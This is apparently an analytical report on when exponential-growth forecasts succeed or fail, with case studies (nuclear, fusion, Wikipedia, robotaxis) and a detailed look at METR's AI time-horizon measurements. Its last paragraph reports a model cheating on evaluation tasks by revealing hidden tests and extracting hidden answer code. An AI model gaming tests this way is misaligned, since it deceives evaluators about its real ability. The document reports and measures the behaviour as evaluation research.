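| World, by the IAEA | 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 GW | about 360 GW | 3 to 5 |

The 1972 forecast and the actual figures come from *Nuclear Power Development*, a textbook chapter whose world total is for 2003. The 1980 forecast is from the IAEA. The AEC, the US agency then in charge of nuclear power, also forecast a range in 1972, which Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* gives as 825 to 1,500 GW. Even the low end was eight times too high. World capacity has hardly grown since 2003 and was 377 GW at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*.

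The IAEA's forecasters assumed that the doubling time of nuclear capacity would lengthen from about three and a half years in the late 1970s to seven in the 1990s. If capacity had kept growing at the rate of the previous ten years, it would have reached about 56,000 GW by 2000, roughly six times the total they expected for all the world's power plants. Even with the assumed slowdown, their forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, so a forecast that allows for a slowdown can still be badly wrong if the slowdown comes much earlier than expected.

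Nuclear forecasts were too high partly because forecasters overestimated demand for electricity. Before the 1973 oil crisis, they expected it to keep growing by 7% or 8% a year. Other energy forecasters made the same mistake. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a review in which nearly every long-term forecast overestimated how much energy the United States would use.

The IAEA's own figures show roughly how much demand mattered. The forecast implied that nuclear plants would make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, but by 2003 they supplied only about a sixth of its electricity. Their share of capacity was even smaller, because reactors run for more hours than most other plants. Nuclear power's smaller share therefore explains a factor of at least 2.4 in the tenfold error, which leaves a factor of no more than about four for slower growth in total capacity.

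By the end of 1982, American utilities had canceled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, counted the reasons the utilities gave, which often overlapped.

| Reason the utilities gave | Canceled reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | about half |
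| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, never for this reason alone |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Utilities may not give their real reasons for cancelling reactors, so EIA checked the stated reasons against industry-wide data. Lower demand was not always enough to justify a cancellation, because a new reactor could have replaced expensive oil and gas plants, but it gave a utility short of money a good reason to stop building. Regulation similarly made existing problems worse, adding years and costs to projects that already took longer and needed more capital than coal plants. By 1982, EIA expected new reactors to have a clear cost advantage over coal in only two regions of the country.

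Most of the decline came before its best-known explanation, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Utilities never finished any of the US reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. A 1979 study by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, used the government's pre-accident forecast for 2000, which had already fallen to 340 GW. Nearly four fifths of the gap between the 1972 forecast and the eventual 98 GW had therefore opened before the accident. The accident made recovery harder because regulators issued no operating licenses for ten months and then required new emergency plans.

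The collapse in reactor orders did not show up in capacity figures for years because reactors take so long to build. The number of working US reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, although utilities ordered no new ones between 1979 and 1991. According to the IAEA, world nuclear generation doubled between 1980 and 1985, so an observer looking only at output would have found a healthy five-year doubling time.

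Orders and near-term forecasts gave much earlier warning. Goodman and Krymm printed a series of forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. These rose from 40 GW in the 1962 forecast to 151 GW in the 1971 forecast, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. Around that time, utilities faced harder terms from lenders and became unsure about future demand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Goodman and Krymm discussed financing, licensing and public acceptance at length but still published 3,600 GW as the reference case.

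### Fusion energy

A fusion reactor has to keep a gas of hydrogen nuclei hot and dense long enough for them to fuse and release energy. Physicists track progress with the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time (a measure of how long the gas holds its heat). *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiled results from many experiments, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) brought the record up to date. The table gives selected records for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the gas with magnetic fields, as multiples of the 1969 result.

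| Date | Machine | Triple product (1969 = 1) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 1 | – |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 1,200 | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 6,000 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 40,000 | 9 years |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 370,000 | 14 years |

From 1969 to 1995 the triple product doubled every 1.7 years on average, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. By 1995 it had reached 11% of the level planned for ITER, an international machine under construction in France. At that rate, the remaining 3.2 doublings would have taken until 2000. No tokamak has broken the 1995 record since. SPARC, a smaller private machine, may be the first to do so. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, with a projected triple product nearly eight times the record.

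The average obscured a long slowdown. With the nine-year doubling time of the early 1990s, the same calculation gives a date in the early 2020s. That is much closer to current plans, although a doubling time based on two records is not very reliable.

Nearly all the progress came from building new machines. Eight different tokamaks set the nine successive records in the compilation between 1969 and 1995. Raising confinement time from 0.28 seconds, in the record TFTR experiment, to ITER's target of 3.7 seconds requires a much bigger machine or much stronger magnets, and nobody completed such a tokamak after the 1990s. JET ran again with deuterium-tritium fuel in 2021 and 2023 and produced record amounts of energy, but those experiments aimed at longer pulses, not at a triple product record. The trend probably stopped because the next machine was too large and slow to build, since there is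 no sign in the compilation of a physical ceiling just above the 1995 level.

The triple product was also becoming a poorer measure of progress toward a power plant. TFTR set its record at a temperature of 43 kiloelectronvolts, but further increases in the triple product are most useful between about 10 and 30 kiloelectronvolts. In 1997, JET achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak (fusion energy released divided by energy delivered to the fuel) with a lower triple product than TFTR's.

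Progress resumed with a different method at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses tiny fuel capsules with lasers. In December 2022 it ran the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered, with a gain of 1.5, and by April 2025 it had reached a gain of 4.13. It would therefore also have been wrong to conclude from the tokamak record that fusion research had stalled. These gains leave out the much larger amount of electricity needed to run the lasers, and Wurzel and Hsu stress that the physics is only one of many conditions for a commercial plant.

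### Wikipedia

By the mid-2000s, several researchers had described Wikipedia's growth as exponential. They attributed it to an exponential rise in the number of editors and to each edit prompting others. In *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth*, Stolfi (2009) found that the number of articles followed one exponential curve until about January 2006 and a different one afterward, with a fairly sharp change between them. Monthly additions peaked at about 60,000 in 2007 and then fell by a third, according to American Libraries.

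*The Singularity is Not Near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) examined 224 million edits to the English Wikipedia. The number of monthly editors peaked at 820,532 in March 2007, then stayed between 650,000 and 810,000. The most active group, with more than 1,000 edits a month, grew from an average of 204 people in 2005 to 505 in 2006, a doubling time of about nine months. It then reached 643 in 2007 and 665 in 2008.

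People took about two years to recognize the slowdown, even though the public records were complete. Ed Chi, who co-wrote the paper, told Time in *Is Wikipedia a Victim of Its Own Success?* that his group did not realize until mid-2009 that the slowdown was real.

Suh and colleagues considered four explanations and had data for two of them, one of which was growing resistance to new content. Excluding vandalism and automated edits, editors reversed 2.9% of edits in 2005 and 5.8% in 2008, and occasional editors had the highest share of their edits reversed. The share of new pages that survived deletion fell from 78% in 2005 to 72% by the end of 2007.

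Deletions alone cannot explain the slowdown. A fall in survival from 78% to 72% cuts the number of new articles by about 8%, far less than a third, and survival rose slightly in 2008 while growth stayed weak. Resistance also increased gradually, whereas growth in the number of editors stopped abruptly. Resistance may still have contributed if rejected newcomers gave up, but the study did not follow individual editors, so it cannot show whether they did.

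The group's earlier research supported another explanation, that a growing share of work went into discussion and rules instead of articles. The other two explanations, a shortage of easy topics and poor editing tools, were speculation. A shortage of topics fits the timing, because article growth slowed more than a year before the number of editors peaked. But Wikipedia also stopped unregistered users from creating articles in December 2005, just before the break that Stolfi found, so the evidence can't distinguish between these two causes.

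An encyclopedia has no obvious point of completion, and the first estimates of Wikipedia's final size were too low. When the English edition had 2.8 million articles, Wikipedia's editors replaced their exponential model with logistic curves that levelled off at 3, 3.5 and 4 million. The edition has since passed 7 million. As with other early S-curve fits, the data showed that growth was slowing but were not enough to determine the ceiling.

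### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. None of this happened by the predicted dates.

These forecasts were not based on a published doubling time, but California's reports on test cars seemed to provide one. Companies had to count disengagements, the times when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, averaged 11,154 miles per disengagement in the data used in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019). By 2020 the average was 29,945 miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If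 the figures are comparable, the distance doubled about every year and a half.

These figures may not be comparable, because a company can raise its average by testing on easier roads and because definitions differ. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), for example, Waymo counted every time the automated mode was switched off, while California asked only about those relevant to safety. Later figures do not form a clear trend. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts Waymo at around 60,000 miles after 2020, but a reader's comment in the discussion of calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a much weaker source, gives about 10,000 for 2024.

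It was harder to decide how many miles per disengagement would count as finished. Human drivers have about 2.1 accidents per million miles, or one every 476,000 miles. If every disengagement would have led to an accident, Waymo's 11,154 miles per disengagement was 2% of the human level, with 5.4 doublings remaining. But most disengagements would not have led to an accident. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* assumes one accident for every 12 to 50 disengagements, which puts the same car at 29% to 117% of the human level. Extrapolating from the doubling time could therefore have given a completion date anywhere from that time to eight years later.

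Proving that self-driving cars were safe enough took far more driving than making them work on an ordinary day. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate was below one per 100 million miles. Waymo's 2020 safety data covered 6.1 million miles, more than 500 years of driving for an average American. The company needed roughly 50 times as many miles, and it could not drive them quickly without many more cars.

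Getting public permission to operate was another obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets after the vehicles blocked traffic, interfered with emergency crews and injured bystanders. Ford had already closed its driverless venture in 2022.

Waymo kept expanding, and by September 2026 its public service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger,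 so their ability to drive is no longer the only limit on the business.

Commercial driverless taxis arrived later than forecast. Waymo opened a small service near Phoenix in 2020, but service in many cities came about five years after the dates Ford and Lyft had given. Zimmer's forecast about private cars was wrong, and a few thousand taxis are not evidence that it was only a few years early. Some skeptics deny that the cars drive themselves even now, because people sometimes help them remotely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* that the rate of human intervention will be the key measure of success.

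### Were the warnings visible at the time?

Anyone who starts with a list of failures can find warnings that look obvious in hindsight. These four cases also can't show how often fast early growth stalls, because they were chosen for having stalled or run late. A fairer test would check whether people could see each warning before the outcome was known, and whether successful projects showed the same signs.

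Some of these signs also appeared in cases that succeeded, so they are not proof of failure. The doubling time lengthened before the tokamak trend ended, but solar power's doubling time also lengthened, and solar output kept growing. In 1998, the genome project's costs were falling more slowly than planned, yet it finished early.

Skeptics have also made wrong predictions. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner, but rapid growth followed over the next two years.

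The more useful warnings were about something specific that further growth depended on. Falling orders meant fewer reactors ten years later, whatever the capacity figures showed, and a new tokamak record required a machine that needed funding. For clock speed, the warning came from published calculations of how much heat faster chips would produce. Wikipedia's early warnings were weak, which makes it the strongest counterexample here to the claim that such failures can be seen in advance.

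| Case | Outcome | What broke | Warning visible at the time | Same sign in a successful project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Failed forecast, about ten times too high | Demand slowed while costs, financing and regulation got worse; the 1979 accident added to this | Forecasts for 1980 fell from 1972; lending terms were harder by 1974 | No: the genome project moved its target dates earlier |
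| Fusion (tokamaks) | Trend stopped in 1995 | Nobody completed the larger or stronger machine that the next step needed | Doubling time lengthened from 11 months to 9 years | Yes: solar power's also lengthened |
| Wikipedia | Trend broke in 2006 and editor numbers peaked in 2007 | Unclear; probably fewer easy topics and more barriers to newcomers | Editors reversed a rising share of edits, but still under 5% in 2006 | No clear equivalent |
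| Driverless cars | Paid service late; forecast about private cars wrong | Rare failures, the miles needed to prove safety, and loss of permission | Miles per disengagement had no agreed link to accidents | Partly: the genome total also counted easy and hard sections equally |

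## Criteria drawn from the historical record

The genome project, solar power and computer chips suggest six conditions under which a doubling argument should work:

- The number measures what people want, and they agree on the finish.
- The finish is below any ceiling.
- The driver is known and can sustain the remaining doublings.
- Few doublings remain compared with those already observed.
- The remaining work is no harder than the work done.
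- Growth does not meet more resistance as its share rises.

The conditions do not come from nuclear power, fusion, Wikipedia or driverless cars, so these cases can be used to test them. The fourth condition fails, and most of the others need rewording.

### Forecasting a rate and forecasting a finish

A rate forecast predicts how large a quantity will be after the next doubling or two, while a finish forecast predicts when it will reach a goal. A finish forecast also requires a correct estimate of the total and a growth rate that holds through the last doubling.

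A forecast can be close on growth rate and still be far off on the completion date. Solar output in 2025 was only about 15 months behind the level implied by Kurzweil's 2008 growth rate, but his completion date will probably be more than a decade too early.

GreenBiz did a similar calculation for wind and solar together, whose share of world electricity grew by 15% a year from 2015 to 2020. It calculated that they would reach 45% in 2030 and 100% in 2033 if this continued, though it expected growth to slow. The 2033 date is an arithmetic error, since 45% growing at 15% a year would not reach 100% until about 2036. The path to 45% also implies a share of about 22% in 2025. Solar supplied 8.8% that year and, as Ember reports, had only just overtaken wind, so the actual combined share was below 18%. After five years, the actual share was therefore about two years behind the forecast, which is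 a tolerable error for most purposes.

### The goal and the ceiling

Nobody can calculate the fraction completed without an agreed definition of completion. Genome sequencing had one, but in forecasting solar power, Kurzweil confused supplying all electricity with supplying all energy. By 2016, that mistake left 3.2 doublings uncounted. Tankwa (2026) also warns energy researchers against treating cumulative totals, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts from the same accounts.

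The strongest counterexample to requiring an agreed endpoint is the transistor count, which had no endpoint but followed the longest-lasting trend. An agreed endpoint therefore matters for predicting a completion date but not a growth rate. Three of the four failures lacked an agreed endpoint or used a doubtful measure. Nuclear power had neither problem, since capacity was what the forecasters wanted to know, but their forecast was still ten times too high.

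A ceiling matters because growth can slow long before reaching it. In 1965 Moore knew that a square inch of silicon had room for about four times as many components as his target. Heat, however, limited clock speed to far below the 20 GHz that Intel expected.

Genome sequencing is a counterexample to the pattern of growth slowing as it approaches a ceiling. Nobody can sequence more than 100% of a genome, but the total sequenced kept doubling roughly every year until it reached about 92%. Sales of a new product slow as buyers who don't yet own one become scarce, whereas the sequencing laboratories had maps of what remained and could target it.

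Looking for a ceiling would have helped little with the four failures. The tokamak records show no physical limit just above the 1995 level, and nobody knew Wikipedia's final size. The nuclear forecasters stayed well below their ceiling, but they had overestimated the whole electricity market. A known ceiling below the level needed for completion is enough to reject a forecast, but the lack of a known ceiling only weakly supports one.

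### The driver

Growth continues only as long as its causes do. In 1975 Moore saw that one of the three sources of growth he had identified was nearly exhausted, and he correctly predicted a slower rate. The genome project, by contrast, had funding authorized through 2005 and a plan that needed no new invention.

Moore's law is also the best argument against requiring a known driver. *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes it as an extremely strong trend that survived several changes of chip technology and has no clear cause. One suggested explanation is that the industry used the trend to set its own goals, and another is that low-friction markets naturally improve at some exponential rate. A forecaster in 1971 who insisted on a guaranteed driver would have rejected the trend, because nobody could have promised the research spending it needed.

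The failures support a narrower condition, that someone has already secured what the next few doublings need. Nuclear growth needed orders and loans, and loan terms were worsening by 1974. A new tokamak record needed a larger or stronger machine, which nobody finished. Driverless taxis needed public permission, which companies could not secure in advance. Checking for this condition would have been useless for Wikipedia, because its growth depended on volunteers who had made no commitment to contribute.

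This condition also covers only a limited period. Reactor orders showed what would happen over about the next ten years, and in 1997 the genome project had eight more years of funding, so neither could have justified a 30-year forecast.

### The number of doublings

In four of the cases, the two forecasts that needed more doublings than had already been observed came true, while the two trends that needed fewer stopped. The genome total had doubled only 1.4 times in the year before November 1997 and had 5.2 doublings to go, and Moore in 1965 had seen 5.6 doublings and needed 10.3 more. Clock speed had doubled 5.6 times in the 1990s and needed about four more doublings, and the tokamak record had doubled 15.3 times and needed only 3.2 more to reach the level planned for ITER.

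The count is therefore no use for predicting whether growth will continue. It still affects the size of the error in the date.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends a related rule, called Lindy's law, for trends that nobody understands. The best guess is that such a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of lasting at least t more:

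T / (T + t).

In 1995 the tokamak trend was 26 years old and had to continue for another 5.4 years, so the rule gives it an 83% chance. The genome total in 1997 had about one year of large-scale growth behind it and had to keep growing for another 5.2, so the rule gives it 16%. Two cases cannot refute a probability, and the essay recommends using a model of the process where one exists. In both cases people knew what the next step required, which was better evidence than the age of the trend.

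### Harder work and growing resistance

The fraction completed counts every unit equally, so it is misleading if the hard units come last. For example, the last 8% of the human genome took 19 years to sequence. Rising difficulty does not always slow the trend, however. Transistor counts kept doubling even though each doubling took far more research than the one before.

When the work got harder, chip makers could pay for more research, but more sequencing machines of the old kind would not have finished the genome. Nearly every project has harder work ahead, so that alone predicts little. Trying the present method on a sample of the hardest remaining units is more informative. The two leading genome centers knew in 1998 that 5% to 10% of the sequence would need separate treatment. Driverless car companies had no sample of their hardest cases because the failures that mattered most were too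 rare to observe.

Resistance that grows with a technology's share is easiest to see in national electricity systems. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) that the growth of wind and solar in a country stops accelerating when they reach about 3% of its electricity. Growth is then steadier for a long period, with occasional bursts.

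The world total has not followed this pattern. Solar supplied about 4.7% of the world's electricity in 2022, and its output doubled over the next three years, partly because new countries kept adopting it. In 2021 Cherp and colleagues noted that half of the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C required solar to gain more than 1.4 percentage points a year, and thought the world might find it hard to match the fastest countries. Solar gained 1.8 points in 2025.

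Shell's *Not all roadmaps follow viable roads* (2017) predicts that a technology's growth rate will start to fall once it supplies more than 1% of the energy system. It argues that if the last doubling took five years, the factories built for it would then stand idle. This is a good reason to doubt a finish date for solar, but it does not apply to every project. Sequencing laboratories, for example, could use their machines on other genomes afterward.

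None of the cases supports a fixed share at which growth must slow. Driverless taxis lost permission to operate in some places while they were still a tiny part of traffic. Resistance matters when it cuts off something growth depends on, so it belongs with the check on what drives growth.

### The cases compared

The table applies all six conditions to what people could have known at each date. The doublings seen are those in the record used to calculate the growth rate, and solar's doublings are counted toward all energy.

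| Case | Right measure, agreed finish | Finish below ceiling | Driver secured | Doublings seen / remaining | Method works on the rest | Little resistance | Rate forecast | Finish date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, 1997 | Yes | No | Mostly | 1.4 / 5.2 | For about 92% | Yes | Right | Right for 92% |
| Solar, 2008 | No | No | Partly | 1.6 / 13 | Partly | No | Nearly right | Probably over a decade early |
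| Transistors, 1965 | Yes, a level for 1975 | Yes | Partly | 5.6 / 10.3 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| Clock speed, 2001 | Yes | No | No | 5.6 / 4 | No | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | Yes | Seemed so | No | 3.7 / 5.3 | Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tokamaks, 1995 | No | Yes | No | 15.3 / 3.2 | Only with a new machine | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wikipedia, 2006 | No | Unknown | Unclear | 1.3 / no finish | Probably not | Partly | Wrong | Not possible |
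| Driverless cars, 2020 | No | Yes | Partly | 1.4 / 0 to 4 | Unproven | No | Unclear | Announced dates about five years early |

The verdicts for tokamaks and Wikipedia apply to a simple extrapolation, because nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for either. Many of the other entries are judgment calls, which are hard to make fairly when the outcome is known.

Eight famous cases can't prove much. The first condition gives a warning in three of the four failures, but a condition that gave warnings by coin toss would do at least that well 31% of the time. With six such conditions, there is an 89% chance that at least one would do so. The check on the driver gives a clear warning in only two of the four failures. The better reason to trust that check is that people know how the reactor and tokamak trends ended, and in both cases further growth needed something that was missing.

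### Advice from forecasters

Modis's rules for S-curves overlap with these conditions. He requires a well-defined population that can multiply and competes for a limited resource. He also says a forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred while the data were accumulating. For example, a rival's new product is no reason to doubt a sales forecast if rivals launched several during that period.

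This check is useful, but a forecaster can excuse almost any failure by calling the surprise unnatural. Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law, whereas Tankwa considers S-curves regularities in the data, not causes. The cases support Tankwa's view. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising and a missing machine stopped progress on the tokamak record, and a fitted curve could not have revealed either fact. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer likewise recommends using the S-curve to decide what to measure, but warns that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

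In the closing part of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Spyros Makridakis adds that stated error ranges are usually too narrow and that forecasters should compare their method with a simple alternative. For a doubling argument, the obvious alternative is a straight-line extrapolation. Doubling was more accurate by decades for the genome, but the straight line was somewhat more accurate for solar after 2016.

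Another approach is to look at how similar past projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this reference class forecasting and traces it to a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works. *Taboo “Outside View”* objects that people sometimes use the term for loose analogies, when a real reference class needs a larger sample of more similar cases. The eight cases here do not meet that standard.

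For solar power, the countries that adopted it early are a better reference class. Jakhmola and colleagues found in hindcasts that measures based on the phases of national growth beat both year-on-year trends and fitted S-curves. Looser analogies can still help a little. Petropoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which 69 people with some expertise forecast the outcomes of large infrastructure projects. They did better when they worked through similar past projects than when they used unaided judgment, and better still when they pooled their analogies in groups.

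### Questions for an AI trend

| What the cases support | What it affects | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The number measures an agreed goal | Finish date | What could a model do at the chosen level, and is that what the forecaster wants to know? |
| No known ceiling is below the finish | Both | Could anything, including faults in the test, keep the number from getting there? |
| Someone has secured what the next doublings need | Rate | Until what year have companies secured enough chips, power and research? |
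| More remaining doublings mean a larger error | Finish date | How far does the date move if the doubling time is wrong? |
| The present method works on the hardest remaining part | Finish date | How well do current models do on a sample of the hardest tasks? |
| Resistance is not cutting off what growth needs | Rate | Are costs, regulation or public opposition already slowing the next step? |

The first question is open even for time horizons, because a horizon measures ability only on a particular set of tasks, as Fithian points out.

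The cause of the trend may matter more than errors in its measured rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for METR's long-run doubling time. For the period since 2023, it gives a faster doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Going from a one-hour horizon to a month of work would take 2.1 years if the horizon doubled every 107 days and 4.5 years if it doubled every 223 days.

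Slower growth in computing power could cause a much longer delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that better algorithms depend on investment in computing, and conclude that time horizons grow in proportion to that investment. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, they estimate that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued. They also assume that AI cannot keep speeding up its own development through better software alone. If it can, the delay would be shorter.

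## The length of task AI can complete: the trend and its forecasts

The time horizon of the best AI models rose from about five hours of human work in November 2025 to about a work week in November 2026. Two more doublings would take it to a work month. Independent checks have supported the growth rate, but METR has few tasks long enough to test a one-month horizon. Reaching that horizon would also not mean that AI could do a month of most people's work.

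### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours, for example, is one hour. Fithian reports that METR typically collected about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert.

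METR then gives the model the same instructions, connects it to software tools and runs it six times on each task. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR doesn't count the time the model takes, though models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve has the same S-shape as a logistic growth curve, but it describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

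ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β) minutes.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures give a β of about 0.56 and determine the rest of the curve.

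| Time the task takes people | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take people about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

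The 80% horizon also comes from the fitted curve rather than a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledges that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom independently. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In their reanalysis, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while METR's method implies about 60% if the runs are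 independent.

Finally, METR plots each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the tasks and models they cover. The first six rows come from METR, and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

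| Task suite | Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (March 2025) | 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Original | 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| Original | 2024 | 109 days | – |
| Enlarged (January 2026) | 2019 | 196 days | – |
| Enlarged | 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Enlarged | 2024 | 89 days | – |
| Old and new tasks combined (November 2026) | – | 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

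METR rounds the 196 days up to seven months, the figure that most people quote.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. All 14 were from 2023 or later, so METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, and the long-run doubling time stayed the same.

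The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both doubling times describe much the same models over the same period, so the drop is a change in the measurement.

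The acceleration also appears on the original suite, so the new tasks did not create it. The doubling time there shortens from 196 days to 165 and then 109 as the starting year moves later. In August 2025, before the new suite existed, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* reports that when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, the doubling time was under three months, although the human completion times were estimates.

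Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several measures of AI progress for acceleration. It found acceleration in three of them, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML, a test in which models have no external tools. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because only about a year of data precedes the suspected change. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be limited to work that is easy to check automatically, and METR's original tasks are of that kind.

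The most recent horizons fit a doubling time of about four months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the enlarged suite. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which works out to a doubling every 113 days. Going from Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour work week in November 2026 is 2.9 doublings in about a year, or one every four months. Comparing two models at a time is crude, but both comparisons give a doubling time much shorter than seven months.

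### Too few long tasks

As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that the models could not do. The January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

Cost is probably one reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. At those rates, hiring four people to attempt one month-long task would cost $33,000 to $67,000 before bonuses, and some of them might fail.

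The error ranges are wide because there are so few long tasks. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* cites this interval as a sign that there was too little data for reliable conclusions. The enlarged suite narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, but the upper bound is still more than four times the lower, a difference of about two doublings.

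When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%) depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve, so small decisions in the analysis matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

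In June, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

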